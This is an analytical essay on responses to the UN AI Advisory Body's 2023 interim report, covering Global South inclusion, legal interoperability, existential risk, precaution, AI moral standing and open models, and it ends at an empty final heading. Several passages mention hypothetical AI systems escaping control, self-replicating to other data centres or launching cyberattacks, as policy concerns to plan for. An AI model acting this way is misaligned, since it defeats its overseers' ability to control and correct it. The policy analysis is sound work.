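# Reception and critiques of the UN AI Advisory Body's December 2023 interim report

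## What did the interim report propose, and who responded to it?

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (AI) published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 21 December 2023. The report proposed five guiding principles and seven "institutional functions", meaning tasks that international governance of AI should carry out, but left open which institutions should do the work. The Advisory Body then asked for comments and received more than 250 written submissions before the final report came out in September 2024.

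### The Advisory Body and its diagnosis

Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, according to the UN (2023) press release. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the UN page about the group, all serving in a personal capacity rather than on behalf of their employers. (Some accounts give 38, probably because the terms of reference provide for 38 members plus a "member Secretary".) Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a vice-president at Google. Other members included the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, Sony's chief technology officer and the British computer scientist Wendy Hall. In *Making AI work for everyone*, Hall and Hawes (2024) thought the group differed from other international initiatives because it included Russian and Chinese members and was determined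 not to leave out the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The UN AI Advisory Body produced its interim report in 56 days, ten days before the end-of-year deadline in its terms of reference. Guterres called this "a world record" when he and several members met reporters at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 17 January 2024. According to the UN transcript of that meeting, Manyika put the number of internal meetings at 400 "by one count". Draft slides on the Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* project instead list 40-odd working-group meetings and one meeting in person, in New York, two weeks before publication. The report was a majority consensus, and the Advisory Body noted in an annex that it expected no member to endorse every point.

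In the interim report, the Advisory Body observed that only well-resourced states and large technology companies have all the data, computing power and skilled people needed to build advanced AI. The benefits therefore go to a few companies in even fewer countries, while more than 2.6 billion people still lack internet access. The harms are also unevenly distributed. Governments, companies and international organisations had already written many guides and frameworks with similar language about fairness and transparency, but they had not agreed on how to put them into practice, so AI developers in many countries regulated themselves. The Advisory Body called these problems a "global governance deficit" and argued that the UN, to which nearly every state belongs, had a role in correcting it.

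The Advisory Body's final report of September 2024, also called *Governing AI for Humanity*, quantified the interim report's diagnosis. It counted which states had joined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all seven, and 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none. The seven countries are the members of the G7, and no others could have joined every initiative because one of them is the G7's own. The second figure is more informative, though it depends on leaving out the UN's own efforts, such as the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from its cultural agency, UNESCO.

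The Advisory Body kept its discussion of risks deliberately brief. It called a complete list of risks for all time "a fool's errand" and provisionally grouped risks by who or what they could harm: individuals, groups, society, the economy, ecosystems, and values and norms.

### Five principles and seven functions

The guiding principles are general rules for whatever institutions may come. In plain words:

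1. All countries and all people should have a part in governing AI and a share in its benefits.
2. States should govern AI in the public interest, with binding norms that they enforce, because self-regulation by companies is not enough.
3. AI governance should develop in step with the governance of data, and should promote "data commons", which are pools of data for public use.
4. Governance should be universal, should work as a network that makes use of existing institutions, and should be multistakeholder, so that companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments.
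5. Governance should rest on the UN Charter, international human rights law and other commitments that states have already made, such as the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 development targets for 2030.

The fifth seems to have caused the least disagreement. Ian Bremmer, a member who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told reporters in Davos that the fundamental principles were the easiest to agree on because the UN already had them. Several respondents later objected to the wording of the principles.

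The seven functions run from studying AI to enforcing rules about it:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading, through an independent expert process like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments.
2. Make different countries' AI rules compatible with one another, or "interoperable", and ground them in international norms, through a Global AI Governance Framework with the UN's endorsement.
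3. Develop and harmonise standards, safety measures and methods of managing risk.
4. Help countries, especially in the Global South, to develop and use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Cooperate across borders on talent, computing power, data sets and open-source models, in the service of the SDGs.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
7. Hold those who build and use AI to agreed norms, which might include legally binding ones.

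A table in the report breaks these down into 15 smaller tasks and estimates how long each would take to set up. Six, including looking ahead for new risks and bringing governments together to compare policies, would need six to twelve months. The hardest three would need 36 months: enforcement, verification that AI systems comply with international law, and an emergency capacity that would include "off-switches".

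The text shows signs of haste. Under the first function, the Advisory Body described a scientific process to tell policymakers every six months or so where the technology is going. In the table, however, the task labelled "scientific assessment" is a six-monthly review of governments' AI policies. Bryson (2024), in *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, an academic's reply to the consultation, wrote that the document reads "as if it had fragmented authorship", which seems fair on this point at least.

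The seventh function also lost some of its caution on the way to the public. The UN press release listed "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions. In the report itself the Advisory Body wrote only that it could not rule out a need for legally binding norms at the global level, and added that non-binding ones could play an important role too. (The binding norms in the second principle are ones for member states to enforce.)

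The interim report named the tasks but not the institution that would carry them out, an approach the Advisory Body called "form follows function". The Advisory Body had looked at about a dozen existing organisations, including the IPCC, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and concluded that none was an exact model for AI, although it could learn from each. In Davos, Manyika said that the members could not "just do a copy and paste". Another member, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, said the members had argued about this, and that some wanted to "put a marker down now" because they feared nobody would otherwise care about the report. Schaake thought it inappropriate to announce after six weeks that they knew how to govern AI globally. The Advisory Body left the question of form to the second phase, for which its terms of reference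 expressly allowed it to propose a new agency.

### The launch in the press

The news coverage suggests that the fear that nobody would care had some basis. No story on the launch from the Associated Press, Reuters or Agence France-Presse (AFP) turns up for the week of 21 December. The earliest wire report found is AFP's from Davos, four weeks later, which Mizzima (2024), a news outlet from Myanmar, carried on 18 January. AFP led with Guterres's remark that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, wanted the UN at the centre of talks on AI governance, and mentioned the interim report as background. Further down, in the version Space War ran, Manyika, who as co-chair of the advisory body was not an independent source, spoke of a lot of support from member states, which wanted to avoid "patchworks" of rules.

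The reporters in Davos were more sceptical than the resulting story. The Financial Times's reporter asked what the members had disagreed about, and Politico's asked whether autocratic governments such as China's would be constructive. Another journalist wondered whether 400 meetings followed by consultation might turn into "a talking shop", and could not see how the members could claim to be bold without making any concrete proposal. Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy and a member of the body, replied that it was better to consult too much than too little.

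Other coverage from the first weeks came from specialists and the UN itself. Digital Watch, a site about digital policy, published a short notice titled *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body launched its Interim Report*. UN News interviewed Artigas in *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI*. In February, the law professor Kaye (2024) examined the report closely in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, published on the website Tech Policy Press.

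The body's creation and its final report both got more press coverage than the interim report. The Next Web's *UN creates AI advisory body to 'maximise' benefits for humankind* (2023) appeared the day after Guterres announced the group, and *The UN takes on AI* (2023) appeared a week after in GZERO Media, which is Bremmer's own outlet. AP, Reuters and AFP all covered the final report in September 2024. AP's story ran as ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*, Reuters' as Business Standard's *UN advisory body makes seven recommendations for governing AI*, and AFP's as Inquirer's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*. The UN's draft slides cite more than 275 media pieces, but these are also about the final report. The final report probably got more coverage partly because it came out days before a summit of world leaders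 and contained concrete recommendations, while the interim report came out just before Christmas.

### The consultation and its respondents

Anyone could comment through an online form. According to eTrade for all's *Interim Report*, a notice on a UN-linked site about digital trade, the form was in English only "due to resource and time limitations", and the organisers would treat every submission as public. The lack of other languages was awkward for a consultation about bringing in the excluded. The UN did translate the report itself, but the cover of the French version, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Gouverner l'intelligence artificielle au bénéfice de l'humanité* (2023), directs readers to a web page that is marked as unavailable in French.

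The form followed the report's headings and, according to Bryson, allowed 3,000 characters for each, or somewhat under 500 words of English. The Advisory Body also suggested questions, such as what should trigger a "red line" for AI, how to police one, and which structure would best carry out the functions. The UN later extended the original deadline of 31 March 2024.

The form was one of several ways to respond. About 18 countries had already given their first reactions at a meeting with member states in early January. Manyika announced further meetings in Geneva, Africa (probably Kenya) and Asia (probably Singapore). The timeline in the draft slides shows in-person Advisory Body meetings in Geneva in March and Singapore in May but none in Africa, although the UN says it held consultation sessions in every region.

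The UN's page for the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), lists more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals, more than 50 consultation sessions, 18 "deep dives" with experts on particular subjects, and over 2,000 participants in all. According to the UN AI Advisory Body slides, the written submissions came from 43 countries, a little over a fifth of the UN's membership.

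Most of the submissions that outsiders can read were posted by the respondents themselves. Organisations that post their submissions usually have a website, policy staff and a wish for attention, and the form's language favoured people who write easily in English. The published responses are good evidence of the range of views and the reasons behind them, but they don't show how many respondents held each view. The same limit applies to the states that spoke in January, whose reactions are on record mainly through Manyika's cheerful summary.

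The fullest published reply from a government is the US feedback, written after the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. That resolution was itself a formal response. In the French text of the draft, the Assembly takes note of the interim report and looks forward to the final one. The OECD (2024), an international body whose members are mostly rich democracies, published its input on the day of the original deadline, with a disclaimer that the opinions were solely those of its authors.

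AI safety researchers also responded. Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote *Interim Report Governing AI for Humanity*, and the Simon Institute, which works on long-term risks in Geneva, posted a response. Article 19, a human rights group that campaigns for freedom of expression, responded too. APC's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) represents both rights groups and the Global South, because the Association for Progressive Communications is an international network with many members there. It is dated May 2024, well after the first deadline.

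Academics and think tanks make up much of the rest. Besides Bryson, they include researchers in the United Kingdom, who jointly wrote *Responsible AI Governance*, and Saad, who wrote *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, with help from other philosophers. CEP, a think tank, based its blog post *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) on the feedback it had sent in.

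There is no known submission from a large AI company. The closest is *Access Alert*, a bulletin from the technology-policy consultancy Access Partnership, which put the Advisory Body's membership at "up to 32". Companies may have felt less need to comment publicly because a Google vice-president co-chaired the Advisory Body.

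## Did the report include the Global South in substance, or only in general terms?

Most respondents who addressed this question thought the Advisory Body had described the Global South's position well, but they were less satisfied with its remedies. Kaye called the interim report's attention to people outside the centres of AI "noteworthy and vital", because Western and Chinese rules may protect people living under them but do nothing for anyone else. IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on technology and social justice, called the proposal for stronger international governance "an important starting point".

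Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town think tank, also agreed with the diagnosis that a few states, companies and individuals get most of the benefits. In *RIA provides feedback on the UN's interim report on AI governance* (2024), it added that the Global South bears a disproportionate share of the harm. It wanted the Advisory Body to look harder at what causes inequality and exploitation, and to call for redress and redistribution.

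Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås, who wrote the blog post for CEP, thought it premature to state as a fact that the benefits go to a handful. Perhaps only very large companies and rich governments can pay for the first innovations, but the gains spread once AI is part of everyday software, and early studies of AI at work found that the least experienced workers gained most. This is a fair point about users, but it doesn't address the Advisory Body's other claim, about who controls the data, computing power and talent. Most of the critics from the Global South cared about that control.

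The interim report is fairly specific about the obstacles poorer countries face, including unreliable electricity, unaffordable devices, tight public budgets and AI development that relies on "cheap and exploitable labour". It is much less specific about what to do. The UN AI Advisory Body wrote that experts from the Global South are often invisible at AI conferences and that "This needs to change", but the next paragraph moves to another subject. In the table of smaller tasks, under inclusive participation, the Advisory Body proposes only to ensure that all countries and groups take part and to "strive for innovative governance" within six to twelve months. The entry does not mention votes, seats or travel money.

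### Gaps in the principles

Kaye found the same problem in the guiding principles, starting with the one on data. The Advisory Body wanted rules that protect personal data "while actively facilitating the use of such data". These aims can conflict, and Kaye found no rule for what happens when they do. If a health ministry holds patient records that would improve a diagnostic system, for example, the principle does not settle whether privacy or innovation should prevail, or who decides.

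Derechos Digitales (2024), a digital rights organisation that works across Latin America, proposed that nobody should train AI on data from public services without the specific knowledge and consent of the people affected. It thought that mixing data protection with data commons risked making the principle meaningless. IT for Change worried that powerful companies might take from the commons and give nothing back. In *Data Considerations for the UN AI Advisory Body's Report*, Gurumurthy and Ashraf (2024) asked for controls against such free-riding and for the communities the data came from to share in the benefits. They wrote the paper for a May 2024 consultation on data to which the Advisory Body had invited Gurumurthy, so the Body was at least willing to hear the argument.

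The fourth principle calls for "universal buy-in by different member states and stakeholders". Kaye asked whether this meant all of them or only a majority. The answer matters much to a small country, which would have a veto if unanimity were required but could otherwise be outvoted. Kaye also noted that the Advisory Body promised multistakeholder "collaboration", which may mean less than the multistakeholder governance used for the internet. Kaye accepted that states would make the final decisions at the UN, but wanted civil society groups and technical experts to have accredited places in the new forums and to be able to chair them.

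Kaye preferred the fifth principle, on international law, and thought it could have come first. But he was surprised that the Advisory Body never mentioned the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), which has done significant work on AI. The report's list of abbreviations includes the interbank payments network SWIFT and the fusion reactor ITER, but not OHCHR. Kaye was not entirely disinterested, since he was the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression until 2020 and wrote a report on AI in that role. However, Derechos Digitales made a similar complaint, and listed reports by UN human rights experts on AI in welfare, health care and border control that the Advisory Body could have used.

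The omission particularly affects the Global South because the UN's human rights bodies are among the few international institutions that regularly hear from civil society in poorer countries. *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024), a study for the advocacy groups Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Non-profit Law, describes these bodies' procedures as relatively open and predictable, although language and cost still keep people out.

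Kaye also found it "puzzling" that the Advisory Body made concentrated power its central problem but did not consider competition law, the usual legal tool against it. The report lists "competitive markets" among policy goals and "power concentration" among risks, but does not include competition law among the remedies. Derechos Digitales wanted the Advisory Body to affirm that states may tax AI companies and apply antitrust law to them, and to recommend against trade agreements that would limit this freedom. APC asked for specific measures against the concentration of knowledge and power. Even Nordås, who doubted the diagnosis, wondered whether existing antitrust law was adequate for markets that AI has changed. The terms of reference may partly explain the omission, since they required the Advisory Body to "fully respect" national, regional and "industry prerogatives". But competition law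 is itself a national prerogative, and the Advisory Body could have said so within those terms.

### Should country X's rules fit country Y's?

The argument about interoperability shows how much the missing detail mattered. The word originally described technical systems that can work together, but the Advisory Body applied it to laws and built its second function around it.

Kaye could not see how the call for interoperable rules followed from the diagnosis that a few companies have too much power. Why, for example, must two countries with very different approaches to data protection make their rules interoperable? Kaye suggested that the main beneficiaries might be multinational companies, which like predictability, and that some 190 jurisdictions might reasonably want rules suited to their own circumstances.

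Derechos Digitales went further, arguing that prioritising interoperability could override states' right to choose their own approach and promote "a race to the bottom". Presumably, if rules had to fit together, stricter countries would come under pressure to drop rules their neighbours lack, as happens in tax competition. Derechos Digitales wanted states to remain free to restrict AI products that are dangerous in their particular context and to impose extra duties on companies. It therefore asked the Advisory Body to delete every reference to legal interoperability, "at least until there is enough clarity on its implications".

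The Advisory Body had a case for common rules, because AI systems cross borders and national rules generally don't. If a company in one country builds a system, a bank in another uses it and the people it harms live in a third, each country's regulator may decide that the matter is someone else's responsibility. The Advisory Body called these accountability gaps, and feared "a global patchwork with too many gaps". It also noted that governments and international bodies did not even share a definition of AI. The report's discussion of the fourth function contains a partial answer to Kaye's question about who benefits. Start-ups, especially in the Global South, need common protocols to test and sell their products across borders. Unlike a large company, a small one in Nairobi or Lima can't hire lawyers for every market.

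The Advisory Body acknowledged a need for different regulatory approaches to "co-exist", reflecting the world's social and cultural diversity. It wrote that international bodies should meet states where they are instead of telling them where they should be. It also warned against overemphasising technical interoperability while neglecting other norms.

How much the two sides disagreed depends on what interoperability would require. If country X bans face recognition in public places and country Y allows it, the two could agree on definitions and test methods, so that one set of test results serves both regulators, and X could keep its ban. Or they could agree that any product approved in Y may be sold in X, which would leave X's ban with very little effect. The Advisory Body did not choose between these arrangements, and its wording added to the confusion. The second function is about interoperability,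 which leaves room for different laws, but one of the tasks under it is titled "Policy harmonization; norm alignment", which suggests making laws more alike.

That wording gave Derechos Digitales reason to worry. But deleting the idea altogether seems excessive, because the milder arrangement would help regulators with small budgets. Derechos Digitales itself wanted the UN to tell countries when another country had judged a system unsuitable on human rights grounds, and shared definitions and tests would make that easier.

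Other civil society groups were more favourable to harmonisation. APC wanted international institutions to promote the harmonisation of norms and rules, so groups that speak for the Global South did not all see it as a threat. Canales and colleagues took a middle position. They thought the section on the second function "leaves much to be desired", both on how it would work and on the role of human rights, and proposed human rights law as a common minimum, based partly on OHCHR's existing work. Countries could then add stricter rules but not fall below the minimum, which would do much to prevent a race to the bottom. Derechos Digitales also wanted human rights law as the main basis for judging AI systems, but still feared that any global standard, even one for assessing human rights impacts, might overlook local concerns and be set at a low level.

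Nordås complained that interoperability seems to be the solution whenever countries cannot agree on standards, but is "easier said than done", and said the final report should examine what it means in practice. The US government thought existing gatherings such as the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to companies and civil society, could host the discussion.

The UN AI Advisory Body's final report kept the aim of turning a patchwork into "a coherent, interoperable whole", but grounded it in international law and the SDGs instead of the interim report's "universal values". This was closer to what Canales and colleagues had wanted. Their organisation, Global Partners Digital, still regretted in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that coordinating norms had received less emphasis than in the interim report, and called this an error. According to CCG and GNI (2026), a submission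 led by an Indian research centre, interoperability is still on the agenda in 2026 as one of the listed themes of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### Who would take part, and how

Canales and colleagues examined 17 existing or proposed mechanisms, most of which the Advisory Body had mentioned, and found limits on inclusion in several of them. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shares its research openly but appears to give civil society no say in decisions. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory expects outside users to bring their own funding. SWIFT and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, are mainly creations of the Global North, and their controls have burdened developing countries most. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, is more inclusive because civil society has a permanent board seat, but vaccine recipients have no direct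 voice. A new AI body that copied these models without changes would exclude many of the people the Advisory Body wanted to include.

APC asked for participation through "built-in mechanisms" and "not merely as an add-on high level goal". It proposed new mandates for international financial institutions to help developing countries build digital capabilities, and public funding to guarantee women safe and equal access to AI infrastructure. It also asked the Advisory Body to consider refugee camps and war zones, where the basic conditions for using AI are worst.

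Derechos Digitales focused more on procedure. It said all countries should have both a voice and a vote in decisions with global effects, people should be able to join meetings online on equal terms, and it should be easier for civil society groups to take part in UN decision-making. It warned against token diversity, by which it meant presenting a varied group of people without making equitable participation possible. To avoid this, it proposed choosing people with ties to wider movements and respecting the nomination processes that groups already use. The Advisory Body would have only partly met this standard. Its members were diverse by region and gender, but the Secretary-General chose them and they spoke only for themselves.

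IT for Change framed participation as a right and wanted the final report to set out ways to protect self-determination, including people's right to debate democratically how AI is designed and used and what it is for. On this view, a country that receives a finished AI system and training to operate it has gained access but has had little say. IT for Change also wanted rights to be non-negotiable in risk assessments, so that no expected benefit could outweigh them.

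The most concrete demand was for human rights impact assessments, which examine whom a system might harm and how. The Advisory Body mentioned them once in its discussion of the functions, as a best practice that a global framework could spread. Derechos Digitales wanted an explicit recommendation to carry them out at every stage of an AI system's life, in public and with the people affected, including prior consultation with indigenous peoples. Canales and colleagues thought the UN should also assess any new governance body before creating it.

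ARTICLE 19 (2023) had asked for something similar in a ten-point submission before the Advisory Body's first meeting. The submission predates the interim report but is a useful yardstick for it. It called for users of high-risk systems to publish impact assessments before deployment, for people whose rights are violated to have a right to complain and to a remedy, and for a full ban on remote biometric identification and emotion recognition. The Advisory Body adopted none of these in that form, though it did note that many jurisdictions consider real-time biometric surveillance by the police an unacceptable risk. ARTICLE 19 was still calling for AI that is "human rights-based" by design in March 2026, in a statement to UN diplomats titled *Informal Stakeholder Consultation On the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

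The Advisory Body did seek African views directly. According to *GCG experts engaged in key AI policy processes* (2024), the Global Center on AI Governance worked with the Advisory Body to host an African consultative meeting on the interim report in March 2024. The online record of *Submission to the UN on the UN Interim Report* (Stone, Adeleke and Adams, 2023), whose listed year is evidently wrong, dates the meeting to 25 March, six days before the original deadline. More than 30 institutions took part, including the South African Human Rights Commission, Nigeria's communications ministry, the African Development Bank and Google. The meeting lasted two hours, or less than four minutes per institution.

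Commentators also disagreed about what the UN should do first. Canales and colleagues advised it to establish risk monitoring and common standards before helping countries get access to data and computing power. They feared that access without safeguards would weaken national regulators, and thought that the access function needed more consensus. But this order would mostly delay help for the countries that already have the least, and Research ICT Africa's call for redistribution suggests the opposite order. The Advisory Body's timetable put access and capacity building at 12 to 24 months, later than most of the research tasks but well before enforcement.

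### How far the interim status excuses the gaps

Kaye acknowledged that the Advisory Body had worked quickly, so readers should treat the language as "a starting point rather than a final landing" and, in fairness, judge the interim report as a set of proposals. The Advisory Body had also promised more research on interoperability and a closer look at human rights.

The short time available seems a good excuse for the missing detail, since the members could hardly have agreed so quickly on how to resolve every conflict between privacy and the use of data. It is a weaker excuse for leaving out OHCHR and competition law, since mentioning them would have taken one line for OHCHR and perhaps two for competition law.

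The final report is a better test, because the Advisory Body had another nine months and all the submissions. In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"*, an assessment from Research ICT Africa, Timcke (2024) credited the Advisory Body with proposing capacity building in the Global South and a global fund to support it. But Timcke wrote that the concentration of power and the technological gap between countries were less prominent than in the first draft, and that redistribution remained "a distant consideration". If Timcke is right, the Advisory Body became more specific about assistance but said less about power, the part of the interim report that many of these critics had liked best.

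Similar complaints about AI governance in general have continued into 2026. CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance* reported the Tech Global Institute's view that the Global North's regulatory frameworks and priorities still dominate the debate. After the first Global Dialogue, a contributor to the Global Network Initiative's *From Dialogue to Action* wrote that the priorities of developing countries, including African countries such as Tanzania, too often get less attention than those of technologically advanced economies.

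## Did the report give the right weight to safety, present harms and development?

The Advisory Body also had to weigh the dangers AI may pose in future against the harm it does now and the good it could do, especially in poorer countries, and it tried to give some space to each. The UN's press release for the launch gave two kinds of work as examples: scanning the horizon for risks, and collaborating on data, computing power and talent for the SDGs. Respondents criticised the balance from opposite directions, sometimes objecting to the same sentence.

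### Two sentences about losing control

The *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) has only two sentences on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly bad and irreversible outcome. One, at the end of a paragraph about autonomous weapons and police surveillance, mentions "concern about uncontrollable or uncontainable AI" that might threaten humanity's existence, and adds in brackets that "there are debates over whether and how to assess such threats". The other is in the sixth function, on monitoring and emergencies. After warning about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on infrastructure, the Advisory Body wrote that it could not rule out "rogue AI escaping control and posing still larger risks".

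The interim report was much blunter about autonomous weapons. It described machines that target and harm people on their own as a red line that "should not be crossed", without a bracketed note about debates.

The table of risks has about 30 entries, ranging from predictive policing and "fake friends" to the stability of financial systems. None mentions extinction or loss of control. The closest entry is the "life, safety, security" of individuals, with examples that include autonomous weapons and self-driving cars.

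### Too little about extinction, or too much?

Saad and 16 other signatories, among them the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, thought this wording could make readers doubt that the threat was serious. The Advisory Body had described the threat as something that concerned some people, presented it as a mere possibility, and expressed doubt about whether anyone could assess it. The signatories said the view that advanced AI might cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation was mainstream among leading AI companies, international leaders and experts. They wanted a new paragraph comparing AI with pandemics, climate catastrophe and nuclear war, which deserve serious attention from governments even though nobody knows how likely they are.

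This is a fair reading of the first sentence, but the hedge is easy to explain. The interim report needed the agreement of most of 39 people. One of them, Wendy Hall, wrote with Ben Hawes soon afterwards that experts' opinions about how powerful AI could become differed enough to surprise "even seasoned observers". They were describing the public argument, but the Advisory Body presumably had similar disagreements.

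The group's complaint about the sixth function is weaker. Saad's submission lists this function among the places that "conspicuously" omit explicit reference to existential risk. The paragraph on the function doesn't use the word "existential", but it includes the sentence about rogue AI. It also mentions "still larger risks" at the end of a list that starts with weapons of mass destruction, which almost certainly refers to severe risks. The group itself relied on the same paragraph when it asked for emergency planning.

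AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, made the opposite complaint. Its response, *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024), objected to the "existential threat" rhetoric in the interim report. It blamed longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, and the money that technology firms and investors spend promoting it. AlgorithmWatch feared that such talk distracts from existing problems and could justify harming people now for a greater good later.

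Two hedged sentences are weak evidence of rhetoric. The report's discussion of risk is mostly about bias, disinformation, surveillance and work. Kaye praised the Advisory Body for this because he thought the debate had dwelt too much on "science-fiction, civilization-ending tools". The fear about justifying present harm also doesn't fit Saad's submission, which concerns the coming decades and asks for the same precaution against large-scale harm to vulnerable populations. An argument's funding may be a reason to examine it closely, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

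AlgorithmWatch also quoted Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who said regulation should start from the harms that people "experience and will likely experience". It then recommended concentrating on existing harms, leaving out the likely future ones that Türk had included. It made a better point about priorities, because the Advisory Body wanted greater efforts against "as yet unknowable harms", and it is hard to see what a regulator could do about those. However, monitoring and incident reporting need not require a choice between present and future harms, since one reporting system could cover both a biased welfare algorithm and a model that its developers could not stop.

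In their joint response, Bryson and her student Barbora Bromová rejected the existential framing for a different reason. They see AI as a loose collection of programming techniques and services, so they think it makes no sense to ask what "AI" will do. They suggested rewording the sentence on rogue AI to say that a system might escape control temporarily, as arguably happens in stock-market "flash crashes", which people had so far resolved quickly. This is a good argument against treating all AI as a single entity, but a weaker one against the narrower worry that one system, or many copies of it, might do things its operators cannot stop. A trading program that misprices shares is also a poor guide to how a general-purpose model that can write and run its own code might behave.

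In April 2024, Nordås argued that the UN's specialised agencies could handle AI use by use for now, because she thought artificial general intelligence, by which she meant systems that teach themselves and go beyond their original training, was "most likely decades away". That forecast looks much less plausible now, which weakens the case for relying on agencies that each see only one kind of use.

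APC applauded "the overall balance of potential positive and negative impacts" in the report's structure. The report does cover both, with a section on opportunities followed by one on risks. But APC's comment is about the balance between good and bad effects, not between present and future harms, so it does not settle the disagreement between Saad's group and AlgorithmWatch.

### Precaution and rehearsal

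The Advisory Body mentioned the precautionary principle once, as a lesson from environmental policy, writing that uncertainty "should not lead to governance paralysis". Saad's group wanted to make it a sixth guiding principle, with wording from the UN's Rio Declaration on the environment. Under that wording, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective prevention where damage might be serious or irreversible. The Advisory Body asked only that governments do something, without specifying which threats call for early action or limiting that action to cost-effective measures.

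Others outside the existential risk community wanted something similar. APC also asked for the precautionary principle, and for a halt to risky development beyond a threshold set in advance, arguing that some risks are unacceptable and mitigation is not always enough. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (2024), a group of volunteers from many sectors under the UN's Internet Governance Forum, devoted most of its submission to skills, infrastructure and inclusion, but it shared the worry about losing control of AI and proposed several red lines. One would forbid AI systems to replicate or upgrade themselves without a human's express agreement, and another would forbid them to give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction. The network also wanted a public "denylist" of people and organisations that had crossed a line.

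Industry wanted less precaution. In its response, CCIA (2024), a Washington trade association for technology companies, proposed reserving binding obligations for "tangible harms and well-established risks" rather than possible future uses. This would leave few binding rules against dangers that nobody has yet seen. It also puts CCIA on the same side as AlgorithmWatch here, although they disagree about nearly everything else.

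Saad's group thought the sixth function should include preparing for emergencies as well as responding to them. It proposed crisis exercises in which officials from different states act out scenarios. In one, researchers discover that an openly released model poses a biosecurity risk, and in another, a system departs from its intended behaviour and launches cyberattacks or copies itself to other data centres. States could also agree beforehand on what they would do if AI passed certain thresholds of capability or computing power, including a coordinated pause in development.

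The Advisory Body had already listed an emergency capacity with "off-switches" among its longer-term tasks, an item Bryson called "silly but mostly harmless". The exercises seem a better place to start, because they need no treaty and would soon show whether anyone had the authority to use an off-switch.

### AI systems that might matter morally

In the same submission, Saad's group discussed the moral standing of AI systems, which the Advisory Body had not mentioned. An entity has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake, as those of people and many animals do. The group argued that future AI systems might have it too, if they turn out to be conscious, sentient or capable of agency. It therefore wanted to change the first guiding principle, which says AI should be governed "by and for the benefit of all". Infants, future people, animals and perhaps some AI systems cannot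 take part in governing, so a reader might conclude that "all" excludes them. Deleting "by and" would fix this, provided the word "inclusively" stayed.

To show that experts take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously, the group cited two surveys. In one, only 9.69% of philosophers of mind rejected consciousness in future AI systems. In the other, only 3.03% of consciousness scientists denied that present or future machines could be conscious. People can decline to reject an idea without believing it, so the figures support little more than keeping the question open. But the group was asking for roughly that. It wanted advanced systems to be evaluated for signs of consciousness and similar capacities, and their welfare to be considered if there is a realistic chance that they have any of these capacities.

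This request is in tension with the group's wish for more safety. Keeping a powerful system under control may require monitoring it constantly, restricting it or deleting it, which could wrong a system that has moral standing. Saad's group acknowledged the conflict and asked the Advisory Body to explore ways of avoiding it, but did not propose any.

### Should the UN promote open models?

Developers of an open model publish its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The Advisory Body noted that researchers were still debating whether this was safe. Elsewhere it was more enthusiastic. It wrote that sharing models could spread the benefits of AI, compared collections of adaptable models to generic medicines, and included the "responsible sharing" of open-source models in the fifth function. Nordås found the result "somewhat incoherent"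 but thought the Advisory Body was right not to take a position. It did take one, however, by promoting responsible sharing.

APC asked the Advisory Body to go further and present open source as a "vital network and platform for inclusive collaboration", not only as a cheaper way to get access. Saad's group wanted the phrase on open source removed from the fifth function, calling it questionable and premature. It argued that publication is irreversible. A model may be safe on the day of release, but others can then strip out the safeguards, retrain it to bring out dangerous abilities that nobody had noticed, or combine it with other tools to add new ones.

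The comparison with generic medicines is weakest on recalls. A regulator can recall a faulty medicine, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a file. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence proposed a global recall mechanism for "contaminated" large models, which could work for a model that a company runs on its own servers but not for one that thousands of people have downloaded.

Saad's group instead suggested selective openness, with wide access to safe and useful services but private weights. This would preserve many of the benefits, but the owner would still control prices, terms and access, which is a considerable drawback for respondents who saw concentrated power as the central problem. The argument from irreversibility is strong for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but weak for a small model that translates crop advice into Swahili. If the Advisory Body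 had limited the fifth function to models of the second kind, APC and Saad's group might have disagreed less.

Industry seems to have cared less about the idea. CCIA endorsed the fifth function but omitted the words about open-source models when quoting it, perhaps by accident.

### Benefits, hype and "missed uses"

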